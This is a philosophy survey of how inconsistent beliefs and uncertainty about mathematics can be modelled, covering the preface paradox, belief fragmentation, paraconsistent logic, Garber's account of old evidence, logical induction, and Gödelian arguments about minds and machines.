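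Smith also argues from a legal case in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that exactly one of them paid. Convicting all 100 would mean knowingly convicting an innocent person, which Smith thinks is close to deliberately framing someone. By the same reasoning, a person who kept all the beliefs about the letters would knowingly believe a falsehood. Littlejohn replies that knowing that some belief in a large collection is false differs from knowing which one it is. Someone who learns that letter 37 is false must stop believing it, but someone who learns only that one letter is false faces a 1% risk of error with each, which is smaller than the risk they already tolerated. This reply seems right, because courts that convict thousands of people on strong evidence also know that some of them are innocent, and we don't conclude that they should convict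 nobody.

The defence doesn't extend to the mathematician. If n beliefs can't all be true, at least one is false whatever the facts are, so their probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and at least one belief has a probability of error of 1/n or more. For the author's 101 beliefs, that minimum is just under 1%. For two beliefs that contradict each other, it is 50%, so at least one of them is no more likely to be true than false, and Littlejohn doesn't count such a belief as rational. Inconsistency is tolerable in the preface case because the risk of error is spread over so many beliefs.

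### Fragments and clusters

A model of belief has to cover both the author and people whose contradictions are plain mistakes. David Lewis in 1982 and Robert Stalnaker in 1984 proposed that a person's beliefs are divided into several fragments, each internally consistent, and that the person consults different fragments for different tasks. Because the person doesn't combine premises from different fragments, a contradiction between fragments doesn't lead them to believe everything.

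Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, adapt an example of Lewis's. Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east–west when he walks to Leicester Square in London, and as running north–south when he goes there by train. He uses each picture for one kind of journey and never concludes that the road runs both ways.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, describe such an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. The full paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), makes this precise. In the standard model an agent has one set of worlds that it has not ruled out. Here it has a collection C(w) of such sets, each containing at least one world. If we call these sets clusters, the definition of belief becomes:

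The agent believes φ in w if and only if T ⊆ [φ] for at least one cluster T in C(w).

Let p be "Charing Cross Road runs north–south". Andy has a train cluster, where p is true in every world, and a walking cluster, where p is false in every world. He therefore believes p and believes ¬p. But he can't believe "p and ¬p", because every cluster contains at least one world, and that sentence isn't true in any world.

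Beliefs in this model are not closed under conjunction or believed implication, because the premises can come from different clusters. But Andy still believes every logical truth and every consequence of any single belief. The same would hold if belief required truth in only most of the remaining worlds. In effect, Andy has become two omniscient agents, each with less information. *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* also defines implicit belief: Andy implicitly believes whatever is true in every world that belongs to all his clusters. No world belongs to both of his clusters, so he implicitly believes everything.

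If arithmetic holds in every possible world, "91 is prime" cannot be true throughout any cluster, so the model can represent Andy but not the mathematician unless the modeller adds impossible worlds.

### Can fragmentation solve the preface paradox?

How well clusters represent the author's beliefs depends on how the modeller chooses them. Suppose one cluster makes all 100 claims true and another makes the preface true. The model then gives the author the right 101 beliefs, but also a belief in the sentence "all 100 claims are true", which has a probability of only 0.37.

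Giving each claim its own cluster removes that belief, but it also removes useful ones. If the book says that the First World War began in 1914 and that it ended in 1918, the author could no longer conclude that the war lasted about four years. Having a cluster for each pair of claims, 4,950 in all, would let the author combine any two claims but not all 100. The resulting beliefs are about right, but the clusters are implausible as a description of how the author's memory is organised.

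Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the preface involves no rational inconsistency. In Lai's version, the author is a historian called Anna. If her beliefs don't form a unified system, Lai argues, the requirement of consistency doesn't apply to her, because it presupposes such a system. If they do, Anna resembles a logically omniscient agent who has every claim and its justification in view at once, and such an agent would have no reason to write the preface. Lai compares this to a book with only two claims, whose author would find it absurd to add that one of them is false while vividly remembering both and the reasons for them.

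Neither part of this argument succeeds. Anna's 101 beliefs can't all be true, even if she isn't required to be consistent, and a perfect memory doesn't strengthen her evidence. If each claim has a 0.99 probability of being true, a two-claim book has a 2% chance of containing an error and a 100-claim book has a 63% chance, however well the author remembers it. In reply to a similar worry, Lai argues that if we had to allow for evidence we haven't encountered, we couldn't even believe that a room we just left still has furniture in it, since a very skilled thief might have emptied it. But such a theft is very unlikely, whereas Anna's book more likely than not contains an error.

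Littlejohn gives a version of the paradox that doesn't depend on limited memory. Friends write interesting facts in a visitors' book, and the last one writes that an earlier entry is mistaken. Even if everybody has memorised the whole book, it seems rational to believe every entry. Fragmentation doesn't explain Anna's case, because it explains how people can have inconsistent beliefs without noticing, and she has noticed the inconsistency.

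### Access tables

A collection of clusters doesn't specify when the agent uses each one. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but confidently describes a fat, beardless man to a sketch artist. A second witness does the reverse. Both believe that the culprit had a beard and that he did not. Their lists of beliefs are the same, and so are their pairs of clusters, even though they will choose different men at the next line-up.

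Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a kind of situation where the agent has to choose or answer, with the information the agent can immediately use in that situation. Here are two rows for the first witness and two for a man called Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour.

| Agent | Elicitation condition | Accessible information |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Picking the culprit from a line-up | He had a thin face and a beard |
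| Witness | Describing the culprit to a sketch artist | He had a fat face and no beard |
| Jack | Hearing "Beatrice Ogden" and having to say where she lives | She lives in apartment 23-H |
| Jack | Hearing "23-H" and having to say who lives there | Nothing relevant |

Jack has no contradictory beliefs, but he can use his information in only one direction. An ordinary phone book has the same limitation. It contains the same listings as a book sorted by number, but it is of little use to someone who has a number and wants the name. The information in two rows can also conflict without the agent being confused. For example, competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most of them will say that they begin by steering right.

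To predict what an agent will do, we find the row for the agent's present situation and assume that the agent acts on the information there to get what it wants. But if the conditions are too specific, the table becomes a list of everything the agent would do. Elga and Rayo say that the conditions should be fine enough to cover the agent's behaviour and coarse enough to reveal patterns in it, but they offer no rule for finding this balance. Aaron Norby objected that unless we can say in advance which fragment will be active, fragmentation only redescribes the behaviour it should explain. Johnston (2022) takes up this argument in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*. The objection has less force against Jack's table, because the table predicts that he will also fail if someone asks for the name in writing or over the phone.

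Access tables also cast doubt on the definition of belief as truth throughout some cluster. Consider a person who can spell "dreamt" but can't solve a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in "mt". *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) represents this person with a table in which each row contains probabilities that obey the usual laws. The claim that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" has a low probability in the row for working on the puzzle and a high one in the row for having "dreamt" in mind. If a high probability in some row were enough for confidence, the person would be confident both that the claim is true and that it is false. If confidence required a high probability in every row, the person would not be confident that it is true. Both results are wrong. Elga and Rayo instead attribute a belief to someone when the whole table predicts enough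 of the behaviour we expect from a person with that belief.

The 2021 paper also uses the table to model logical thinking. A villain offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a disguised contradiction, but Watson at first gives it a fair chance of being true. He then considers its parts one at a time. At each step, the obvious logical facts about the parts he is attending to become available in every row. Eventually the probability of the whole sentence falls to 0, and he turns down the bet.

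Each row of the table lists probabilities for possible worlds, and no possible world makes a contradiction true. Elga and Rayo therefore represent Watson's uncertainty with worlds where words such as "and" work differently. That makes his ignorance of logic look like ignorance of English. The same treatment did not fit the number theorist, who fully understood the Riemann hypothesis. Elga and Rayo answer that a logical belief shows up mainly in what people say and infer, so a table can represent it through facts about words even though the belief is not about words.

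### Changing the logic instead

An agent whose beliefs are divided into fragments can keep classical logic, because contradictory premises are held in separate fragments. Paraconsistent logics let an agent reason from contradictory premises together, because they reject explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every sentence. Many of them block explosion by rejecting disjunctive syllogism, the step from "A or B" and ¬A to B.

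Graham Priest's logic LP, published in 1979, stops a contradiction from entailing everything by allowing a sentence to be true, false or both. ¬A is true whenever A is false, and "A or B" is true whenever at least one of A and B is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where all its premises are true, even if some of them are also false. Suppose that A is both true and false, while B is only false. "A or B" is true because A is true, and ¬A is true because A is also false. But B is not true, so the argument from "A or B" and ¬A to B is invalid. The step from A to "A or B" remains valid.

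A modeller can use LP without holding that any sentence really is both true and false. The agent believes its stored sentences and everything that follows from them in LP. If the mathematician has stored only the two statements about 91, "4 is prime" doesn't follow.

The agent is still omniscient about LP, as it would be about any logic weaker than classical logic. LP has exactly the same logical truths as classical logic, so the agent believes all of those truths. It also believes "91 is prime and 91 is not prime". But it misses easy inferences that need disjunctive syllogism, such as Zoe's conclusion that there is no dog, even when nothing it believes is contradictory.

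*Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* discusses a related logic by Hector Levesque, in which an agent may fail to believe "p or ¬p" because it is not aware of p. The agent may also believe "p and ¬p", or believe p and "if p, then q" without believing q. But an agent who is aware of all the basic sentences in a logical truth believes that truth, however complicated it is.

### One contradiction in three models

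Andy's beliefs about the road make it easy to compare the models. As before, let p be "Charing Cross Road runs north–south". Andy believes p on the train and ¬p on foot. Suppose that on the train he also believes "if p, then r", where r is "Trafalgar Square is at the southern end of the road". Let q be the unrelated sentence "the Thames is dry".

| Does Andy believe this? | Clusters | Closure under LP | Classical closure |
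|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ¬p | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p and ¬p | No | Yes | Yes |
| r | Yes | No | Yes |
| q | No | No | Yes |
| Every logical truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LP and clusters both keep Andy from believing that the Thames is dry by blocking the step from "p or q" and ¬p to q. In LP he believes both premises, but the inference is invalid. With clusters the inference is valid, but "p or q" holds throughout the train cluster and ¬p throughout the walking cluster, and neither cluster has both premises.

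In the row for r, clusters give the better result. Andy believes p and "if p, then r" in the same frame of mind, and someone who does so would normally conclude r. The inference fails in LP, and would fail even if Andy had never walked there and did not believe ¬p. Clusters also avoid attributing the flat contradiction to him. But in all three models he believes every logical truth.

### A contradiction within a single task

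Clusters model Andy well because he is never on foot and on a train at once. But suppose he plans his walk from the station while still on the train. Both pictures of the road are now relevant to the same task. If he uses only one, the modeller has to specify which. If he combines them, no world fits both, so he believes everything. The real Andy would probably notice the conflict and look at a map. Lewis expected people to correct such conflicts once they notice them, but clusters don't represent the correction, and an access table can only record its result in a new row.

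Johnston argues that people sometimes notice that two of their beliefs contradict each other, but keep both and reason with both. In Johnston's example, Joseph has tried several times to give up smoking and has now resolved to try again. His record supports the belief that he will smoke again, but his resolution requires him to believe that he won't, because he can hardly plan to do something he thinks he will not do. He is considering an expensive bet with a friend that he won't smoke for a month. Considering only his record would make the resolution pointless, while considering only the resolution would ignore how difficult quitting has been. Johnston concludes that Joseph should take both beliefs into account, and that a well-functioning reasoner will sometimes be inconsistent.

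Johnston discusses an opposing argument from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. If evidence strong enough to justify a belief can't support both it and its negation, anyone who believes both has formed at least one of the beliefs badly. Johnston replies that this assumes we can weigh all the reasons on one scale, but a record of failure and a decision to stop are different kinds of reasons.

Joseph's case is good evidence that people draw on conflicting lines of thought within a single decision, which strict fragmentation rules out. It is weaker evidence that he believes both conclusions. He could instead hold the consistent beliefs that he has often failed, that he has decided to stop and that the outcome is uncertain. Johnston doubts that suspending judgement or settling on a middling probability would help Joseph decide. But probabilities are especially useful for bets. Leaving aside any help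 the bet gives his willpower, Joseph should accept even odds only if he thinks he is more likely than not to succeed.

The logician Gottlob Frege is a harder case for fragmentation to explain. Frege built a formal system as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that it was inconsistent. Until then Frege had accepted all its axioms and drawn no absurd conclusions about numbers. He had used the axioms together for one purpose, so fragments that correspond to different tasks can't explain this.

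Elga and Rayo divide Frege's state of mind more finely, according to the sentences he was attending to. Every obvious consequence of his axioms appeared somewhere in his access table, but he could access the instance of his Basic Law V that leads to the contradiction only when he had that instance in mind, as he did after reading Russell's letter. This fits the history, but each fragment now corresponds to a moment of attention. Frege avoided believing everything because he had not yet thought of a particular sentence, so the explanation depends on what a reasoner will think of next. Elga and Rayo suggest that a rational agent turns to whatever it expects to be most useful, given the information in its present row. Frege had little reason to expect that instance to be useful before the letter arrived.

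## Degrees of belief in unproved mathematics

The author in the preface paradox could trust each claim without being certain of it, and mathematicians often treat conjectures the same way. They will say that one is almost certainly true and that another is about as likely to be true as false, although they can prove neither. The standard laws of probability don't allow this kind of uncertainty, even though credences seem a natural way to describe it.

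### What coherence requires

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. We can picture coherent credences as a total weight of 1 spread over the possible worlds. The credence in φ is then the combined weight of the worlds in [φ], where φ is true. Logical omniscience returns in two lines:

- If φ is a logical truth, [φ] contains every world, so φ has credence 1.
- If φ entails ψ, then [φ] ⊆ [ψ], so ψ has at least as much credence as φ.

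Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give an example about the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose arithmetic holds in every possible world. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the digit is not a 7, a coherent agent must give the claim that it is a 7 credence 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give that claim credence 1/10, which is incoherent in both cases.

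### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the number must still grow exponentially, meaning that for some fixed number c greater than 1, no method always finishes within cⁿ steps.

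Complexity theorists proved many results by assuming the hypothesis was true. For example, if the hypothesis holds, it also takes exponential time to decide whether a network of n points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by one of its AI models. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. Since √log n grows without limit, this number eventually falls below cⁿ for every c greater than 1. But √log n grows very slowly, reaching 10 only when n is about 10⁴³.

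The claim about colouring is false too. We can turn any such colouring problem into a 3-SAT problem with three variables for each point, one per colour, so the new algorithm also solves these colouring problems in less than exponential time.

The refutation follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, so a coherent agent who was certain of those axioms would have given the hypothesis credence 0 all along. In September 2026, a theorist with credence 0.9 and a sceptic with credence 0.2 were both incoherent.

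A coherent agent would also have had no use for the results that assumed the hypothesis. The credence in X given Y is the credence in "X and Y" divided by the credence in Y, so it is undefined when Y has credence 0. And if we read "if … then" as in classical logic, the agent was already certain of both "if the hypothesis holds, colouring takes exponential time" and "if the hypothesis holds, colouring doesn't take exponential time". Theorists had proved the first, but a proof of the second would have astonished them before the refutation.

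### Bets and unnoticed consequences

The usual argument for coherence treats credences as betting prices. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a sentence regards 90p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true. If their credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets that they regard as fair individually but that together lose them money in every possible world. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book.

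A theorist who paid 90p for a ticket on the Exponential Time Hypothesis was sure to lose in this sense. But a bookmaker could have exploited the theorist deliberately only by knowing some mathematics that the theorist did not. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990. Losing a bet to someone who knows more is not usually a sign of irrationality.

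Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that coherence should depend only on the inferences a person has actually made. On this view, a person must be certain of a logical truth once they know that it is one, and must give ψ at least as much credence as φ once they have seen that φ entails ψ. Someone who knows p and "if p, then q" but has never combined them to infer q is not incoherent by this standard.

Suppose a theorist has a credence of 0.9 in the Exponential Time Hypothesis and 0.6 in the claim that colouring takes exponential time. By Hacking's standard, these credences are acceptable until the theorist learns that the hypothesis implies the claim. At least one must then change, but the standard doesn't specify whether to raise the 0.6, lower the 0.9 or do both.

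Hacking's requirement also gives little guidance on which credences are reasonable before anyone has found a logical connection. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals that relax the laws of probability until somebody proves an implication. For example, a randomly chosen 100-digit number has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. Before anyone has tested the number, Hacking's requirement permits a credence of 0.9 as well as one of 1/230.

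### Uncertainty about what entails what

Daniel Garber proposed a different repair in response to a problem about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. They were already certain of this evidence e, so their credence in it was 1, and their credence in the theory h given e equalled their credence in h. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, the oddity therefore could not raise anyone's confidence in the theory.

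Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that h entails e. To represent this discovery, we need to allow a credence between 0 and 1 in the sentence "h entails e", written h ⊢ e.

Garber treats probability theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time, instead of a scientific robot that knows everything expressible in an ideal language. For Einstein's problem, we enter h, e and h ⊢ e as three separate sentences. We ignore their inner structure, so we treat h ⊢ e as something that may be true or false, like a sentence about the weather. Coherence then applies only to combinations of the three.

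To give the sign ⊢ some of its meaning, Garber adds one condition, a version of modus ponens:

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B)

Here P stands for the person's credence. The condition gives credence 0 to the case where A is true and entails B, but B is false. Garber proves that it still leaves room for uncertainty about every entailment except those from a tautology to the negation of a tautology. (A tautology is a compound sentence that is true whichever of its parts are true.)

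The following table uses the numbers from one of Garber's examples. The evidence e has credence 1, so it doesn't need a column.

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The scientist's initial credence in the theory is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist discovers that the theory entails the already known evidence, only the column headed "h entails e" remains, and the credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

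The model works equally well with other numbers. If we replace 0.3 by 0.1 and make each of the other three entries 0.3, the theory still starts at 0.4 but falls to 0.25 after the same discovery. So Garber shows that finding an entailment can raise a scientist's confidence, but not that it must. Garber accepts that historical work has to establish whether Einstein's credences were of the right kind.

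Some omniscience also remains, because the agent must be certain of every tautology built from the calculator's sentences. Recognising tautologies is essentially 3-SAT again, since a compound sentence is a tautology exactly when no combination of truth values makes its negation true. Garber's agent no longer has to know what the theory entails about Mercury, but it must still solve, instantly and without error, the kind of problem the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns.

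### Arguing from a hypothesis and from its negation

Mathematicians sometimes prove a theorem twice, first assuming that an unproved hypothesis is true and then assuming that it is false. In 1914 John Littlewood used this method on a question about primes. The logarithmic integral is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. For x equal to one million, it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. The estimate was too high in every case that anyone had calculated, but Littlewood proved that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

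One half of Littlewood's proof assumes the Riemann hypothesis. The other half assumes that the hypothesis is false, in which case the error in the estimate would swing too widely to stay on one side of zero. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed that this second assumption is false. By explosion, it and the usual axioms together imply every statement, including "4 is prime". Nobody drew that conclusion in the 112 years between the two proofs, and mathematicians considered both halves of Littlewood's argument informative.

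Garber's model can describe their reasoning. Let A be the Riemann hypothesis and B Littlewood's theorem, and suppose someone learns both A ⊢ B and ¬A ⊢ B. If B were false, then either A would be true and entail a falsehood, or ¬A would be true and entail a falsehood. Garber's condition gives both cases credence 0, so the person becomes certain of B, whether their credence in A was 0.5 or 0.99.

People can also reason sensibly from a claim they know to be false. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that when mathematicians are asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, they often answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, rather than that everything would follow. (Elliptic curves are the solutions of certain cubic equations, and Wiles proved the theorem by showing that a large class of them is modular.)

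In Garber's model, a person can be confident that the failure of Fermat's theorem entails that a non-modular curve exists and doubt that it entails "4 is prime", because the condition on A ⊢ B has no effect when A has credence 0. However, the model gives no reason to prefer these credences to the reverse.

### Coherence over a limited set of sentences

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a person's credences need only be coherent over a limited set of sentences. An inference constrains the person only if they can carry it out entirely with sentences in the set.

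The earlier sequence starts with 27 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. Suppose a person's set contains the rules of the sequence, "82 is in the sequence" and "1 is in the sequence", but none of the lines of the calculation between those two statements. The person can then be certain of the rules and of 82 while giving 1 a credence of 0.5. If we add all the missing lines, the set contains the whole calculation, and the person has to be certain that 1 is in the sequence.

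This explains why considering more sentences can introduce an incoherence. But the size of the set is only a rough measure of effort. A person may be considering every line of a proof, mixed in with thousands of other sentences, and not notice that those lines form a proof. Coherence over the set still requires them to be certain of the conclusion.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues change the betting argument instead. Their approach, called logical induction, allows some losing bets, requiring only that no efficient betting strategy can keep winning forever at limited risk.

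In one model, a mechanical process adds theorems to a list day by day. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

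The traders are computer programs. On day n, each takes time polynomial in n to produce a strategy, which sets its orders according to the prices so far. To value a trader's holdings that day, we consider every assignment of truth values to sentences that makes the listed theorems true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits the market.

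For example, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. The trader's possible losses grow until the sentence appears on the list. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so each new purchase gains 50 cents. The trader gains without limit after risking only a limited amount, so these prices fail the criterion.

A trader who sells one share in the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 90 cents just before its refutation gains only 90 cents. The criterion allows the price to be this wrong just before a refutation. It only prevents the price from staying at 90 cents forever, because a trader could then sell another share every day after the refutation appeared.

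*Logical Induction* proves that a program can compute prices that satisfy the criterion. The program combines the efficient traders into a single large trader, adding more of them each day and limiting what each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, if a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents", traders might buy it at any price under 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so they would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so that there is always a price between buying and selling at which traders do neither.

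### What the prices guarantee

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit without end by buying low and selling high. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are fully coherent. The limiting price is $1 for every theorem, $0 for every refutable sentence, and strictly between the two for every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

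Logical induction values shares by assignments of truth values, which is important for undecided sentences. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would measure provability. A share in an undecided sentence and a share in its negation would then both be worthless. In logical induction, exactly one of the two shares is worth $1 under any assignment, so their limiting prices add up to $1.

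Logical induction does better than a program that gives every sentence credence 0 until a proof turns up. That program could also reach the right answers about theorems, but more slowly, because logical induction's prices can rise before a proof is found. Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless series of theorems that are very hard to prove. The price of the nth theorem on day n then approaches $1, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the others.

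Prices also come to match frequencies. If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digits get more distant. This gives a reason to prefer some credences to others before a proof is available, which Hacking's requirement did not.

### What can go wrong on a given day

These guarantees concern limits and long series of sentences, so they imply very little about a single conjecture on a single day. If prices satisfy the criterion, they still satisfy it after we set every price on day 23 to zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". The same holds for changes on any finite number of days, because an efficient trader can gain only a limited amount from those days.

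We also cannot calculate in general how long to wait for a theorem's price to settle near $1. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that is too low after the relevant day. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price has a limit below $1, so for some margin we eventually find a price that is too low. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a system like Peano arithmetic.

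Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to choose which question to work on next. A person deciding whether to spend a year on a conjecture would get no help from knowing that the algorithm will eventually assign it the right probability.

Two markets can both satisfy the criterion and still quote different prices for the same conjecture for a million days. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, develops another model of fair bets on unproved statements and also considers traders with limited computing resources. MacFie relates this model to Doron Zeilberger's "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish results with high probability instead of certainty, and notes that judging such proofs would be partly subjective.

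### How far an incoherence spreads

Credences allow us to compare mistakes. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, a theorist who gave it a credence of 0.99 was further from the truth than one who gave it 0.6, and would lose more on a bet.

We can measure incoherence in a similar way. Someone who gives a conjecture A a credence of 0.7 and its negation 0.4 would pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and 40p for one that pays £1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person would lose 10p. If the credences were 0.7 and 0.31, the loss would be only 1p.

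The two steps of explosion show how much an incoherence affects the credence of an unrelated sentence. Let B be "4 is prime". Since A entails "A or B", the person should give "A or B" a credence of at least 0.7. By the laws of probability, a conclusion that follows from two premises has a credence of at least the sum of the premises' credences minus 1. B follows from "A or B" and ¬A, so the person should give it at least 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1. Someone certain of both A and ¬A would get 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is ordinary explosion. When the incoherence is smaller, the same argument requires only a small credence in "4 is prime".

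This protection disappears if the person applies the laws of probability without limit. Take the ten sentences "4 is prime and the 87,653rd digit of π is 0", "4 is prime and the 87,653rd digit of π is 1", and so on up to 9. The argument above gives each of them a credence of at least 0.1. No two can be true together, so their credences add up, and "4 is prime" gets a credence of at least 1. Graded belief therefore still requires limits on inference, but it keeps a small incoherence from doing much damage in a few steps.

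Logical induction also pushes the prices toward coherence. If A costs 70 cents and its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and must pay out exactly $1. If gaps of that size kept returning, the trader could make unlimited profit, so the prices must eventually add up to nearly $1. In the meantime, the incoherence need not raise the price of "4 is prime" above zero.

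## Gödel's argument about minds and its assumption of consistency

A reasoner can have contradictory beliefs or incoherent credences without believing everything, as long as something restricts its inferences. There is no such restriction in the best-known argument about the limits of human mathematics, which Gödel made in 1951. He applied the second incompleteness theorem to the human mind, treating it as a formal system and assuming that the system is consistent.

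### From a machine's output to a formal system

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, so anyone who wants to apply them to a machine or a person must first find a corresponding formal system. Feferman, in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, describes how to get from a formal system to a program and back. Given a formal system, a program can go through all finite lists of sentences, check whether each list is a proof, and print the last line of those that are. Given a program, the sentences whose codes it prints, together with all their "purely logical consequences", are the theorems of a formal system.

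Adding the consequences does no harm if the program never errs, because whatever follows from truths is true. But suppose a program prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a million correct sums and "91 is prime". The axioms refute the last sentence, so the formal system that is supposed to represent the program proves every sentence in the language, including "4 is prime". Yet the program has printed only one false sentence and may never print another. Adding the consequences therefore assumes infallibility, since the formal system represents the program usefully only if the program never makes a mistake that its other output can refute. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, calls the assumption that humans reason infallibly "extremely brittle", and holds that without it Gödel's result does not limit actual human cognition at all.

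A simulation of a whole brain would need the same treatment. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that we could not break such a program down into axioms and rules. It would work on a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". An axiom system can match the statements the program accepts, but perhaps only after we add their logical consequences.

### Gödel's either-or

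Gödel presented the argument in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951, and the text remained unpublished until 1995. We can set it out as a conflict between three claims:

1. The statements that the human mind can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system F, which includes Peano arithmetic.
2. F is consistent.
3. The mind can see, with mathematical certainty, that F is consistent.

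Suppose that a formal system F proves everything a mind can prove, and that the mind can prove that F is consistent. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, by the second incompleteness theorem. The mind then can't prove it either, which contradicts the supposition. Gödel imagined someone who says that certain axioms and rules are all evidently correct and contain all of mathematics. A person who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and this insight can't be derived from the axioms.

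Gödel took the consistency of F for granted, so we must reject either the first claim or the third. If we reject the first, no machine can match the mind's ability to prove things. If we reject the third, "F is consistent" is a truth that no human could ever prove. This truth would be about ordinary arithmetic, because a formal system is consistent exactly when a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions. Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems of this kind, which no proof the mind can conceive would settle.

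Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but did not claim to have proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed this on philosophical grounds, because he thought that human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. In a footnote to the lecture, he allowed that brain science might one day establish empirically that the brain is a machine and explain how the part that does mathematics works. Feferman calls this possibility the mechanist's empirical defence. Evidence about neurons could support the claim that a certain formal system F describes our mathematics, even if nobody could prove that F is consistent.

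Gödel's disjunction has been better received than the claim that minds surpass machines. Kossak reports that Peter Koellner has provided a formal framework that validates it. But the logician Arnon Avron, in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions* (2020), objects to Gödel calling it a "mathematically established fact", arguing that a refutation of mechanism must also depend on some non-mathematical assumptions.

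One such assumption is that human reasoning is consistent. If F is inconsistent, it proves every sentence. The mind then doesn't surpass machines, since a simple program can print every sentence. No problem is unsolvable either, since F proves both answers to every question. So neither half of Gödel's conclusion follows without the assumption.

### Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) tries to establish that minds surpass machines, rather than a disjunction that includes this claim. Suppose someone proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, and let F be the corresponding formal system. Lucas constructs a sentence G that amounts to "This sentence is not provable in F". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas concludes that a mind can recognise a truth that the machine can't produce.

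The mechanist can add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has a new true sentence that it can't prove. The same is true if a rule adds an infinite series of such sentences, because the result is still a machine. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which the mechanist moves first and must commit to one definite machine, and the mind then finds its flaw.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second book he concludes, more cautiously, that mathematicians don't discover truths using an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

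According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that these arguments fail. A mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true. Feferman points out that Peano arithmetic also proves this conditional. Since F includes Peano arithmetic, the machine can prove this much too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about every machine complicated enough to model a mathematician.

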